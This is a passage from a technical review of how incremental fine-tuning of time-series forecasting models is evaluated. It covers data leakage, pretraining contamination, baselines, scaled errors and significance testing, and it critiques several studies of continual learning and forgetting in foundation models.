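| 10 | Forecast days 8–11 from days 3–7 | Forecast days 11–14 from days 6–10 |
| 11 | Score days 8–11, train on them, forecast days 9–12 | Train on days 8–11, forecast days 12–15 |
| 12 | Score days 9–12, although training has already used days 9–11 | Train on days 9–12, forecast days 13–16 |
| 14 | Score days 11–14, although training has already used days 11–13 | Score the forecast from day 10, then train on days 11–14 |

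The set-ups in both columns train the network on the same days, but the leaky one then scores it on days 9 to 12, just after training it on three of those four. With a horizon of 48, training has already used 47 of every 48 scored values, while a horizon of one leaves no overlap and therefore no leak. Lau and colleagues also object that the leaky version hardly counts as forecasting, since on day 10 the network "predicts" days 8 to 10, which are already over.

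They then reran the earlier update rule, delaying every update until the true values for the whole forecast horizon were available. The networks had no pretraining and were trained on the first fifth of each dataset to forecast the last three quarters. The table gives the mean squared error at a horizon of 48, first for a frozen network and then for the same network with delayed updates.

| Network | Transformer temperature and load (ETTh2) | Road traffic | Electricity use |
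|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 3.39 → 6.25 | 0.77 → 1.46 | 27 → 10 |
| FSNet | 23 → 5.36 | 0.82 → 0.57 | 480 → 50 |
| PatchTST | 6.57 → 5.72 | 0.62 → 0.48 | 17 → 8.6 |

Updating still helped in seven of the nine cases, but it nearly doubled the error of DLinear, a simple linear model, in the other two. Some of the gains are large mainly because the frozen network was so inaccurate. Updating cut FSNet's error on ETTh2 from 23 to 5.36, but a DLinear that was never updated had an error of 3.39. On electricity use, the frozen iTransformer network had an error of 4.9, lower than that of any updated network in the table. Lau and colleagues did not report the same runs with the leak left in, so their results show how much gain remains after the correction but not how much the leak had added.

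Noise probably caused part of DLinear's trouble, because the delayed rule uses only one new pair per update. Lau and colleagues proposed training on small batches of recent complete pairs instead, with an extra update that fills in the values still missing with the network's own forecasts. Their method reduced DLinear's errors to 3.02 on ETTh2 and 0.69 on traffic, slightly below the frozen model's.

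In the notation of *When Tomorrow Becomes Today* (2026), a forecast issued at time $s$ with horizon $H$ can supply feedback at time $t$ only if $s+H\le t$. *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (2026) states the same rule for any label that summarises a period, which becomes available only when the period ends. A target such as average volatility over the next 22 trading days is therefore unusable for 22 trading days, even though it is a single number in the data file. Methods may still use the part of a target that has already been observed, and *Unmix Drift* (2026) describes several recent ones that do.

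### Gaps between blocks, and scaling

A schedule that updates once per segment has the same problem at the edges of its blocks. In the earlier schedule, round 2 trains on days 501–580, validates on days 581–600 and tests from day 601. Suppose the horizon is ten days and the user cuts a table of pairs, with one row per forecast day, at day 580. The row for day 575 then goes into the training set, although its outcome covers days 576–585 and so overlaps the validation block.

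The remedy is to purge, or drop, the rows whose outcomes cross a boundary. Here the user drops rows 571–579 and 591–599, leaving 11 validation forecasts instead of 20. With a horizon of 30 days, no validation forecasts would be left. In *Information Flow and Market Risk*, Lis, Ślepaczuk and Sakowski (2026) purged their data to forecast the volatility of eleven US stocks 1, 5 and 22 days ahead. Before fitting or scaling, they removed the h forecast days preceding each validation or test block for an h-day horizon.

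Scaling can also leak information about later data into training. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) warns against smoothing, decomposing or normalising a whole series before splitting it. Suppose a kiosk sells about 100 ice creams a day until day 800 and 300 a day afterwards. The mean over all 1,000 days is 140 and the standard deviation is about 80, so the early sales are scaled to about −0.5. If they were scaled with past data alone, they would average zero. During training, the network can infer from the low values that sales will rise. A centred seven-day average also leaks, though less, since its value for day 600 includes days 601 to 603. Models that normalise each context separately avoid the scaling leak, provided that nobody has rescaled the series first.

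The stopping point, learning rate and segment length must also be chosen on past data. A researcher who tries five learning rates and reports the one with the lowest test error has tuned on the test period. Lis and colleagues chose their settings once, on the first 252 usable observations, and kept them for the rest of the study. Side information needs the same care, because figures are often published after the date they carry. Singh, Ogunfunmi and Das (2026), in *Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics*, recount a criticism of an earlier bond study for using a given month's economic figures, which agencies may publish up to two months later.

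### Pretraining data from the test period

Even with correct splits, a pretrained forecasting model may already contain information about the test period. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, distinguish direct leakage, where the test series was in the pretraining data, from indirect leakage, where a related series from the same period was. They traced the datasets behind 22 published models and found that only 6% of 401 datasets had never been used to train or fine-tune any of these models. Comparing dataset names is an unreliable way to find overlap, because people rename and rescale datasets. For example, Elecdemand is part of Australian Electricity Demand, with the values divided by 1,000.

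Indirect leakage can be large. Meyer and colleagues cite an experiment that forecast metro ridership in Madrid with a model trained only on other kinds of transport. The mean absolute error was 248 when the bus, road and train data ran through the test period, and 439 when they stopped at its start. This is close to the worst case because all the series move together, so Meyer and colleagues ran a test with a weaker signal. They trained a small transformer on 484 series, seven of them stock indices, and forecast the S&P 500 in 2020 without training on it. Extending the training data for the seven indices through 2020 cut the average error up to 1 May from about 217 to 190. After that date the two versions were equally accurate.

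Direct leakage may matter less than people fear. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) matched US rain-gauge records value by value with Chronos's pretraining data, then compared its forecasts for those gauges with its forecasts for nearby gauges that were not in the data. Chronos did slightly worse on the gauges it had been pretrained on. After adjusting for difficulty, Yang and colleagues estimated that any advantage from pretraining on a gauge's records was at most about 5% of the model's training loss, or up to 5.7% if nearby gauges count as one. However, the study could reliably have detected only a gap of 11.5% or more.

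Yang and colleagues also planted copies of series in a training set and continued training several models on it. Exact copies became detectable after 8 to 80 exposures, depending on the model, but they never did in Salesforce's Moirai. They estimate that Chronos's pretraining covered each day of the rain records about once. TimesFM also picked up near-copies and blends, so indirect leakage is a greater concern for that model.

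Contamination, where the pretraining data covers the test period, biases a fine-tuning study in a direction that is hard to predict. It probably makes the zero-shot forecasts too good, which leaves fine-tuning less to improve. It also gives every version of the pretrained model an unfair advantage over a simple model fitted only to past data.

Methods for detecting contamination work poorly so far. In *TSFMAudit*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned each model briefly on a suspect dataset and compared the result with reference models that had no pretraining on time series. Their theory was that a contaminated model's loss falls quickly while its weights hardly move. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their method scored 0.125. Using low loss alone scored 0.044, since a smooth seasonal series is easy to forecast with or without leakage. The method cleared 97% of datasets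 collected after the models' release, but Li and colleagues had set its threshold to avoid false accusations, so this figure is little help in estimating how much contamination it misses.

Avoiding the overlap is safer. Meyer and colleagues want new test data that begins after the latest pretraining date of any model in the comparison. On a rolling schedule, this can mean a long wait. Ten quarterly segments need two and a half years of data from after the model's release, by which time better models exist. *fev-bench* (2025), a public benchmark, replaces a model's results on any task that leaked into its training with the scores of a strong zero-shot model. Singh and colleagues gave bond yields without dates to TimeGPT, a commercial pretrained model, and did not fine-tune it. They took its failure to beat classical models as a sign that leakage was not an issue, but this is weak evidence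 because a model can benefit from leakage and still lose.

Yang and colleagues found that rain records from after Chronos's release were easier to forecast than older ones, apparently because the pattern of rainfall had changed. Comparing a model's accuracy before and after its release therefore mixes the effects of contamination and ordinary drift. This problem doesn't arise when several methods are compared on the same new period.

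### What to compare

To credit a gain to repetition, a study needs five arms. The errors in this table are invented.

| Arm | Error | What the gap to incremental fine-tuning shows |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 1.00 | Whether fine-tuning on this series helps at all |
| One-off fine-tuning | 0.92 | Whether repeating it helps |
| Incremental fine-tuning | 0.90 | |
| Full retraining | 0.89 | Whether continuing from the latest weights loses accuracy |
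| Simple model, re-estimated every segment | 0.91 | Whether the pretrained network is worth using |

A study with only the zero-shot and incremental arms would show a 10% gain, although repeating the fine-tuning produced only two percentage points of it. All the arms need the same test days, horizon and context, and a similar amount of tuning. The incremental and one-off arms have identical weights in the first test segment, so any comparison of the two begins with the second.

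The simple model has to be re-estimated as often as the network; otherwise the network may win only because its data are newer. Miller, Aldosari and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Deep Learning and Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting*, recommend a random walk (which repeats the last value), an autoregression and a seasonal model with outside variables, the last of which is usually competitive with deep learning when training data are limited. When Singh and colleagues re-estimated their models every five business days on 47 years of US Treasury yields, a classical ARIMA model and the random walk did best overall. In the study by Lis and colleagues, repeating the last available volatility gave the lowest average error at every horizon, but their target was unusually smooth, which suits a forecast of no change.

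### Scaled errors

An error of 15 is small for a supermarket and large for a kiosk. The mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, removes the units by dividing the average error by the average day-to-day change in the past data:

$$\text{MASE}=\frac{\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}|y_{t+h}-\hat y_{t+h}|}{\frac1{L-1}\sum_{i=t-L+2}^{t}|y_i-y_{i-1}|}$$

If a kiosk's sales change by 20 on average from one day to the next and the forecasts miss by 15 on average, the MASE is 0.75. For strongly seasonal data, forecasters often replace the day-to-day change with the change from the same day a week or a year earlier.

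MASE divides a model's error by the random walk's error on earlier data, so a value below 1 does not prove that the model beat the random walk on the test days. If sales triple after a distribution shift and the errors triple with them, a MASE of 0.75 rises to 2.25 until the context covers enough data at the new level, even though the forecasts are as good as before relative to sales. On any single day the denominator is the same for every arm, so it doesn't affect their ranking, but an average over all segments gives extra weight to those just after a jump in sales.

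The measure can also be insensitive to changes in the model. About 73% of the days in the rain records were dry, so Chronos's median forecast was zero on most days. Yang and colleagues found that its MASE was 0.6398, exactly the same score as always forecasting no rain. They advise checking that a measure changes when the model does.

### Is the difference more than luck?

The Diebold–Mariano test, which two economists published in 1995, asks whether one set of forecasts is better than another by more than chance would explain. For each forecast date, subtract one method's loss from the other's to get a difference $d_t$. The test divides the average difference by its standard error:

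$$\text{DM}=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\frac1T\left(\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{H-1}\gamma_k\right)}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of forecasts, $\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences and $\gamma_k$ is the covariance between differences $k$ days apart. A value beyond about ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

The formula includes covariances because the same unexpected events affect forecasts for overlapping periods. Suppose 100 daily differences average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 1. If they were independent, the statistic would be 2.0, just significant. With a five-day horizon, each difference averages over five days, four of which it shares with its neighbour. If the days are independent, the bracket is five times $\gamma_0$ and the statistic drops to 0.9. The 100 forecasts then carry about as much information as 20 independent ones.

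In a study by Lis and colleagues, adding news text to a standard volatility model gave a significant improvement in 2 of 33 combinations of stock and horizon, and neither result remained significant when the test allowed for correlation over more days. Running 33 tests at the 5% level would also be expected to produce one or two significant results by chance. The Diebold–Mariano test also assumes that the average advantage is stable over the test period. A method that is more accurate during a crash but less accurate in calm markets violates this assumption, so a study of shifting data should also report results for each segment.

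For rolling fine-tuning, the bigger problem is the small number of updates. The earlier schedule has 500 test days but only four segments in which the incremental and one-off arms differ. If the two methods were equally good, incremental fine-tuning would still win all four segments with a probability of one in sixteen, so even four wins would not be significant at the 5% level. Cutting the same series into twenty segments gives more updates, but neighbouring ones start from similar weights and often fall in the same regime. Repeating the runs with different random seeds, as Lau and colleagues did, measures the variation due to training but not the variation due to the test period.

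Testing on more series helps if the series are independent. Yang and colleagues counted each rain gauge as one independent unit, rather than each stretch of its record, because stretches from one gauge share a climate and an instrument. Similarly, stocks in one market crash together, so fifty of them in 2020 are closer to one observation than to fifty. The choice of series matters too. Meyer and colleagues cite a study in which 46% of the models could look best, depending on which four test sets were picked.

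## Controlled tests on one drifting series

Liu and colleagues studied whether a pretrained forecasting model keeps adapting when it is fine-tuned repeatedly on the same series. Their motivating example is a transformer whose test error rose after the outbreak of COVID-19, even though they kept fine-tuning it periodically on new data. In their main experiment, from April 2025, they put pretrained and ordinary networks through ten rounds on the same data and compared incremental fine-tuning with full retraining. The results are more mixed than the abstract suggests.

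### Two series and ten rounds

The first dataset, Flight, has hourly figures for seven European airports from January 2019 to December 2021, or 26,304 time steps. *MSGNet* (2024) introduced it, using raw records from the flight-tracking site OpenSky, because the pandemic caused an abrupt change in the data at a known time. The second dataset has half-hourly bike-sharing figures from Chengdu for 34 variables, from March to November 2023, and drifts much less.

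Liu and colleagues chose these two datasets to avoid contamination. The bike data are proprietary, and the team checked that Flight was not in the models' training sets. This rules out direct leakage, but both pretrained models came out in 2024, so their training data may include other series that collapsed in the spring of 2020. That indirect leakage would make the zero-shot forecasts look too accurate.

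Outsiders cannot rerun the bike half of the experiment, and the source of its data is unclear. The work cited for the data is *Rethinking Urban Mobility Prediction* (2023), but its preprint describes Chengdu ride-hailing trips with 2,048 variables and different dates.

Liu and colleagues tested two pretrained models, Chronos and Time-MoE, in several sizes. Time-MoE is a large network that routes each input to a few specialised sub-networks called experts. They compared these models with three small networks that start from random weights: DLinear, a linear model; PatchTST, a transformer that reads a series in short patches; and iTransformer, which treats each variable as one unit of input. Every network received 96 observations as context and forecast the next 96, except Chronos, which forecast 64.

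They cut each series into ten segments. The incremental arm trained for ten epochs on each segment in turn, and the full-retraining arm trained for ten epochs on all the segments so far. Over the ten rounds, the incremental arm therefore made 100 passes over a segment and the retraining arm made 550. They also ran the pretrained models zero-shot.

### Three error ratios

For each segment $p$, Liu and colleagues measured the mean squared error (MSE) of each arm. Write $I_p$ for the error of incremental fine-tuning, $F_p$ for that of full retraining and $Z_p$ for that of zero-shot use. Their three ratios are then

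$$R^{\text{zero}}_p=\frac{I_p}{Z_p},\qquad R^{\text{full}}_p=\frac{I_p}{F_p},\qquad R^{\text{fz}}_p=\frac{F_p}{Z_p}$$

$R^{\text{zero}}$ compares incremental fine-tuning with zero-shot use, and a value below 1 means that fine-tuning helped. $R^{\text{full}}$ compares incremental fine-tuning with full retraining, and a value near 1 means that it was almost as accurate while using less compute. $R^{\text{fz}}$ compares full retraining with zero-shot use. Small networks have only $R^{\text{full}}$ because an untrained network can't produce a useful zero-shot forecast.

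The ratios satisfy $R^{\text{zero}}=R^{\text{full}}\times R^{\text{fz}}$. Suppose the zero-shot error is 1.0, the incremental error is 0.6 and the error after full retraining is 0.3. Then incremental fine-tuning removes 40% of the zero-shot error but still has twice the error of full retraining.

$R^{\text{full}}$ compares two arms that, by round $p$, have trained on the same segments, with ten passes over each. The incremental arm saw the segments one after another, while the retraining arm saw them mixed together, so a high $R^{\text{full}}$ reflects the harm from learning in sequence.

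### What the experiment found

| Ratio | Flight | Chengdu bikes |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental to zero-shot | below 0.7 in most segments, with a spike in the fifth | lower for Chronos than for Time-MoE |
| Incremental to full retraining | much lower for pretrained models; up to 10 for small networks | below 3 |
| Full retraining to zero-shot | 0.2–0.4 for Time-MoE, about 0.3–0.6 for Chronos | lower for Chronos than for Time-MoE |

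On Flight, incremental fine-tuning removed more than 30% of the zero-shot error in most segments for both pretrained models. The exception was the fifth segment, where the pandemic began to affect the data. There, its error jumped relative to both zero-shot forecasting and full retraining, reaching 10 times the full-retraining error for the small networks. Full retraining showed no such spike. Liu and colleagues also list the ninth segment as having a large shift, but they describe a spike only in the fifth.

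After the fifth segment, the small networks stayed further behind their fully retrained versions than the pretrained models did behind theirs. Liu and colleagues attribute this to loss of plasticity caused by an abrupt shift, but forgetting useful older data or overfitting the newest segment would produce the same gap. Comparing each network with a fresh copy trained only on the newest segment would help to separate these explanations.

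The absolute errors are less consistent than the ratios. With incremental fine-tuning on Flight, Time-MoE had the lowest error, followed by the small networks and then Chronos. With full retraining on Flight, small networks sometimes beat larger ones. These results are hard to reconcile with the statement by Liu and colleagues that adapted pretrained models consistently outperform small ones. The statement holds up better on the bike data, where even zero-shot Time-MoE beat the incrementally trained small networks.

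Chronos had lower ratios than Time-MoE on the bike data, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign of stronger continual learning, but Time-MoE was more accurate. Each model is measured against its own zero-shot error, so a model that starts badly has more room to improve. A model whose error falls from 1.0 to 0.6 gets a lower ratio than one whose error falls from 0.5 to 0.4, although the second is more accurate throughout.

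The mini, base and large variants performed similarly. Xie and colleagues cite a compatible result from one-off fine-tuning, where a small Chronos model tuned to each dataset beat larger versions used zero-shot. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found an effect of size on plasticity only after much longer training, so ten rounds are probably too few to reveal one.

### Sustained, but not growing

Liu and colleagues report no consistent fall in $R^{\text{zero}}$ as rounds accumulated, and conclude that plain incremental fine-tuning does not progressively adapt the models to the domain. Their abstract's description of "sustained improvement in predictive accuracy" for Time-MoE and Chronos could easily be misread to mean that the models got better with each round.

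The fine-tuned models stayed ahead of their zero-shot versions in most segments, but the lead did not widen. One good round of fine-tuning would also produce a steady lead if the series did not change much. The experiment did not include models fine-tuned only once, so it is unclear whether rounds two to ten contributed anything. Other evidence suggests that a model fine-tuned only once can become outdated. In *Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025), IBM's TTM was fine-tuned once on the first 2,000 steps of electricity-transformer data and did worse than zero-shot TTM over the rest of the series.

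The evidence for the claim about forgetting is weaker. Liu and colleagues conclude that pretrained models mitigate catastrophic forgetting, but all three ratios use test data from the newest segment, so none measures the updated model's performance on an earlier one. Karaouli and colleagues did test models on earlier data and came to the opposite conclusion.

### The test data come from the same segment

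Liu and colleagues split each segment 6:2:2, so they score each model on the last fifth of the segment it has just trained on. The standard loop scores the model on the next segment, which they never do.

The difference matters most at the break. If the ten flight segments are equal in length, the fifth runs from about 14 March to 1 July 2020. The network trained on data from mid-March to mid-May, when air traffic had already collapsed, and the test covered roughly the last three weeks of June. So the spike shows how a model performs after nine weeks of training data from the new conditions, not how it performs when a shock arrives. An airport planner in mid-March would have had the fourth-round weights, last trained on data from January, which the experiment never tests on the lockdown.

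By June, European air traffic was starting to recover from its April low, so the spike may have occurred because ten epochs on lockdown data had adapted the models too closely to that period just as older patterns were coming back. If so, full retraining avoided the spike because it mixed lockdown data with fourteen months of normal traffic. Liu and colleagues instead attribute the spike to models that had not yet fully adapted to the new distribution. Their explanation calls for more training on the new segment, while over-adaptation calls for less, and the experiment cannot show which is right.

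A good score inside the segment may not carry over to later data. *FETS Benchmark* (2026), a comparison of pretrained models on energy series, includes a preliminary test of this. It fine-tunes Chronos 2 with LoRA and compares it with the zero-shot model on the same 35 rolling windows, for 54 series. Fine-tuning improved the forecasts for only 16 series, mostly the hardest to predict. On German electricity load, the normalised error rose from 0.027 to 0.160, and the share of true values inside the model's prediction intervals fell from 94% to 27%. On French load, the error tripled. Training and validation loss kept falling during fine-tuning, because the validation data came from the same period as the fine-tuning data, not the test period. A test block cut from the training segment, like the one in Liu and colleagues' experiment, can have the same problem, though on Flight the gap of about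 three weeks between training and test data reduces the risk somewhat.

There is better evidence that newer flight data help later forecasts, although it comes from small networks. *MSGNet* compares six networks trained from scratch on Flight under two splits. Both splits test on the final fifth of the series, which starts in late May 2021, but one trains on data up to about February 2021 and the other stops in mid-March 2020, before most of the pandemic. Without the later data, the MSE was 21% to 46% higher. DLinear's MSE, for example, rose from 0.233 to 0.332. Part of the gap must come from training on 14 months of data instead of 25. Still, the test data start more than three months after the longer training period ends, so even the models trained on newer data had to forecast a later, shifted period.

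### Shorter contexts, small test blocks and a faulty formula

Context length is the most important of several other choices that affect how to interpret the error ratios. The 96 observations cover four days on Flight and two on the bike data, so a zero-shot model never sees the same weekday a week earlier, although both pretrained models accept much longer inputs. Fine-tuning can teach the network what a Saturday usually looks like after a Friday. According to Mistral's account of zero-shot forecasting, fine-tuning should help most in this situation. Errors of 0.2 to 0.4 times the zero-shot level may therefore reflect the zero-shot model's short context as much as the benefits of training. The gap would probably shrink with a context of two or three weeks.

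A naive forecast would have shown how hard the task was. On the ride-hailing data in *Rethinking Urban Mobility Prediction*, copying the value from the same time a week earlier gave a mean absolute error of 4.54 at the longest horizon, which beat three of the eleven neural networks. The best network had an error of 3.79.

Forecasting 64 steps is usually easier than forecasting 96, so the unequal horizons should favour Chronos when the models' absolute errors are compared. The advantage is probably small, because errors on Flight grow slowly with the horizon. In the *MSGNet* results, going from 96 to 192 steps changed the error by less than 8% for six of seven networks. Chronos still came last on Flight. The unequal horizons don't affect the ratios, because each one compares Chronos with itself at the same horizon.

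The bike results come from test blocks of under five days, since a tenth of the series is 23.5 days. With a two-day horizon, each block fits little more than two non-overlapping forecasts, and only some blocks contain a weekend. The ratios will therefore vary a lot between segments, and a modest trend over ten rounds, in either direction, would be hard to see.

Liu and colleagues also offer an interpretation of the error that does not work. They scale the true values to mean 0 and variance 1, assume that forecasts are independent of the truth, and obtain

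$$\text{MSE}\approx 1+\sigma^2+\mu^2$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the forecasts. From this they read the ratios as changes in the model's output mean and variance. But a forecast that is independent of the truth is useless. With correlation $\rho$ between the two, the correct expression is

$$\text{MSE}=1+\sigma^2+\mu^2-2\rho\sigma$$

A perfect forecast has $\mu=0$, $\sigma=1$ and $\rho=1$, and its error is 0. The independence formula gives it an error of 2, but gives a model that always forecasts the average an error of only 1. The formula never gives an error below 1, so a ratio of 0.2 would require a zero-shot error of at least 5. The ratios come from measured errors, so this flaw doesn't affect them. Only the commentary on means and variances should be removed.

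Some findings hold despite these limitations. Every arm was scored on the same days, so the comparisons between arms are fair even though the test is lenient. On Flight, fine-tuning on about nine weeks of local data greatly improved forecasts made three to six weeks later, at least for models restricted to a four-day context. Sequential training hurt pretrained networks less than small ones. At the one sharp break, retraining on all the data did much better than continuing from the latest weights. The experiment does not show whether an update helps on the next segment, or whether the tenth round adds anything beyond the first.

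### Later work on the same pattern

The nearest thing to a repeat comes from Lin, Zhang and colleagues, in *ORTCL* (2026). They took Timer, another pretrained forecasting model, and four public datasets that they had kept out of its pretraining: electricity use, weather, road traffic and transformer temperatures (ETT). They cut each dataset into four consecutive segments and updated the model on each in turn. Their own method, ORTCL, changes only the shallow layers of the network. Ordinary fine-tuning on a sample of the new data comes first. The method then replaces a layer's weight matrix $W$ by a rotated version,

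$$W_t^{*}=R_t\,W\,S_t^{\top}$$

choosing the rotations $R_t$ and $S_t$ so that the layer gives the right outputs for both the new inputs and those of the previous segment. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, and the hope is that repeated updates will not distort what the network learned in pretraining.

The table shows the ratio of each method's error to the zero-shot error, calculated from the errors Lin and colleagues report. It lists SD-LoRA, an existing version of LoRA for repeated updates, and then ORTCL.

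| Dataset | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Segment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 0.64, 0.60 | 0.61, 0.56 | 0.75, 0.74 | 0.73, 0.71 |
| Weather | 0.88, 0.84 | 0.72, 0.66 | 0.90, 0.85 | 0.94, 0.90 |
| Road traffic | 0.88, 0.80 | 0.84, 0.80 | 0.89, 0.85 | 1.00, 0.89 |
| Transformer temperature | 0.72, 0.69 | 0.79, 0.78 | 0.87, 0.83 | 0.73, 0.68 |
| Average | 0.78, 0.73 | 0.74, 0.70 | 0.85, 0.82 | 0.85, 0.80 |

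Updating the model almost always beat using it zero-shot. On average, the advantage shrank from about 24% in the first two segments to 15% in the last two for SD-LoRA, and from 28% to 19% for ORTCL. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the advantage also did not grow with the number of updates. Four segments are too few to establish a trend, and the later ones may have left less room for improvement.

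Lin and colleagues also ran a comparison that Liu and colleagues lacked, fine-tuning the whole network separately on each segment with nothing carried over. ORTCL did better than this in the first three segments, but the other continual-learning methods did worse. For most methods, then, starting afresh on the newest segment worked better than inheriting weights from earlier rounds. However, ORTCL learns from a 1% sample of each segment's training data. If the separately tuned networks used all of it, part of their advantage over the other methods may come from having more data. Lin and colleagues also test within the segment, which was the main weakness of the earlier experiment. They add a third pretrained model and four more series on which the gains from updating persist but do not accumulate.

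These tests also lack a replay arm. Yin, Wang and colleagues tested replay with a single update in *R-Tuning* (2026). They adapted six pretrained models, including Chronos and Moirai, to pedestrian counts from a commercial district of Shanghai, recorded every five minutes from January 2024 to July 2025, using only 10% of the training data. Plain fine-tuning cut the MSE on the new series by 39% to 44% but raised the average MSE on five older public datasets by 8% to 14%.

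Yin and colleagues' replay method feeds random noise to the original model and uses the series it generates in place of the unavailable pretraining data. The method adds copies with the fast fluctuations removed, trains on the mixture, and penalises the updated model for departing from the original's outputs. This cut the MSE on the Shanghai series by 41% to 47%, hardly different from plain fine-tuning given the spread between runs, while the error on the old datasets fell slightly instead of rising. A single update on one series cannot show how replay would have affected the flight model in June 2020, when some of the old traffic was coming back.

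## Forgetting across a sequence of different datasets

Repeated fine-tuning can also erase what a network learned from earlier data. Karaouli and colleagues measured this by training each network on four different datasets in turn and measuring its error on all four after every round. They designed the sequences to provoke forgetting, so most forecasters would probably see less of it. The same tables show how each round changed the error on datasets the network had not trained on yet, which matters more to someone who mainly wants good forecasts of later data.

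### Two sequences of four datasets

The first sequence is synthetic. Each of its datasets, D1 to D4, has 2,688 time steps and is a sum of sine waves. D1 combines four waves and D2 combines three, with periods that align so that the whole pattern repeats within the series. D3 and D4 combine ten waves with random periods, and their full cycle is longer than the series.

The second sequence has four daily French energy series: average residential consumption, solar output, the consumption of one household, and wind output. Three are open data from the grid company Enedis and cover 2021 to 2025. The household series covers 2023 and 2024 and was private, so at least one dataset was missing from every model's pretraining. The team has since posted it online, so newer models may have trained on it.

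Karaouli and colleagues compared TimesFM 2.0 (500 million weights), two sizes of Chronos 2 (120 million and 28 million) and SAMformer, a transformer with about 100,000 randomly initialized weights. Each model forecast 128 steps from a context of 256. They scaled every window by the mean and standard deviation of its context and reported the root mean squared error (RMSE). On this scale, forecasting the context's mean gives an error of about 1 if the series keeps its level and spread.

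They trained each network in four ways:

| Training | Data in each round | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | the newest dataset only | from the previous round |
| Cumulative | all datasets so far | from the previous round |
| Independent | one dataset, with a separate network for each | original |
| Offline | all four datasets at once | original |

Sequential training is incremental fine-tuning with a whole dataset in place of each segment. Comparing it with cumulative training, which keeps the old data, shows how much of the forgetting comes from losing access to that data.

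### Backward transfer

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, introduced the usual measure of forgetting. They trained image classifiers on a series of tasks and recorded $R_{i,j}$, the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$. Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on each earlier task between the moment the network finished learning it and the end of the sequence:

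$$\text{BWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i}-R_{i,i}\right)$$

Forgetting lowers accuracy, so it makes this number negative. Karaouli and colleagues use the same subtraction with RMSE, which rises with forgetting, so their value is positive when a network forgets. Their text says that a more negative value means more forgetting, which would be correct for accuracy but contradicts their formula and tables.

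The errors of TimesFM on the energy sequence show how the measure works:

| After training on | Residential | Solar | Household | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residential | 1.82 | 1.22 | 1.72 | 1.36 |
| Solar | 1.84 | 1.11 | 1.51 | 1.71 |
| Household | 2.07 | 1.34 | 1.66 | 1.42 |
| Wind | 2.47 | 1.33 | 1.55 | 1.25 |

Between each dataset's training round and the last round, the error rose by 0.65 on residential consumption and by 0.22 on solar output, and fell by 0.11 on the household data. The average change was an increase of 0.25.

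Backward transfer does not measure how well the network initially learned a dataset. A network that never updates has a backward transfer of zero, however bad its forecasts are.

### How much the models forgot

| Model | Weights | Forgetting, synthetic | Forgetting, energy | Final average error, synthetic | Final average error, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMformer | 0.1 million | 2.04 | 0.45 | 2.28 | 1.69 |
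| Chronos, smaller | 28 million | 0.93 | 0.52 | 1.28 | 1.83 |
| Chronos, larger | 120 million | 1.54 | 0.33 | 1.77 | 1.66 |
| TimesFM 2.0 | 500 million | 0.77 | 0.25 | 1.13 | 1.65 |

Every network forgot in both sequences. On the synthetic data, SAMformer's error on D2 rose from 0.33 just after training on it to 3.22 at the end of the sequence, much worse than forecasting a flat line. TimesFM's error on the same dataset rose from 0.05 to 1.46. Backward transfer uses differences in error, so TimesFM appears more robust than SAMformer. Using ratios would reverse that ranking, because TimesFM's error grew 29-fold and SAMformer's tenfold.

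According to the abstract, larger models are more robust. TimesFM, the largest, forgot least in both sequences, but it also differs from Chronos in architecture and pretraining data. The two Chronos models make a fairer comparison. The larger one forgot less on the energy data but much more on the synthetic data, 1.54 against 0.93. The tables give a single value for each case, with no spread across repeated runs, so even the direction of a size effect is uncertain.

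Most of the forgetting on the energy data came from residential consumption, where the four errors rose by 0.65 to 1.03. The 256-day context probably contributed, because it includes the previous year's values for only the last 19 days of a 128-day forecast. The network therefore has to store the yearly cycle in its weights, which change when it is trained on the next dataset. With a context of 13 months or more, the network could get much of the cycle from its input.

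Cumulative training removed most of the forgetting. On the synthetic data, it lowered the final average error to between 0.58 and 0.89 for the pretrained models and to 1.31 for SAMformer. On the energy data, it lowered the error to between 1.45 and 1.50 for all four models. The networks had enough capacity to fit all the datasets, and they lost accuracy because the old data were no longer in the training set.

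Forgetting also depends on the number of passes over each dataset. When Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained one small network on 20 sets of rotated handwritten digits, one after another, backward transfer worsened from −0.08 with one pass per set to −0.25 with two and −0.40 with five. Final average accuracy fell from 53% with one pass to 43% with five. When they shuffled all the digits together, extra passes raised accuracy. Karaouli and colleagues fixed the number of passes in advance by early stopping on each dataset, which selects the amount of training that best fits the new data, regardless of the effect on earlier datasets.

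### What a round did to data still to come

In the TimesFM table, the errors below the diagonal show forgetting. The errors above it are for datasets the network had not yet been trained on, and they are closer to what a rolling schedule tests. The wind error was 1.36 after training on residential consumption, rose to 1.71 after training on solar output, and fell to 1.42 after training on the household dataset. The update that improved the solar forecasts thus made the wind forecasts 26% worse, although both series measure the output of weather-dependent power plants.

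Training on one dataset could also improve forecasts on another. Training on solar output lowered all four models' error on the household data, and TimesFM's fell from 1.72 to 1.51. Training on the household data itself then raised TimesFM's error on it to 1.66. SAMformer's error on wind fell from 1.53 to 1.32 to 1.25 before it had trained on any wind data, and training on wind then lowered it only to 1.23.

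The household figures are the least reliable. Two years of daily data yield 348 windows, and the 70/15/15 split leaves about 53 for testing. Together, their forecast periods cover only 180 days, so the test contains little more than one independent 128-day forecast. Karaouli and colleagues describe no gap between the three blocks, and if there was none, the training windows contain the true values for about 75 of those 180 days.

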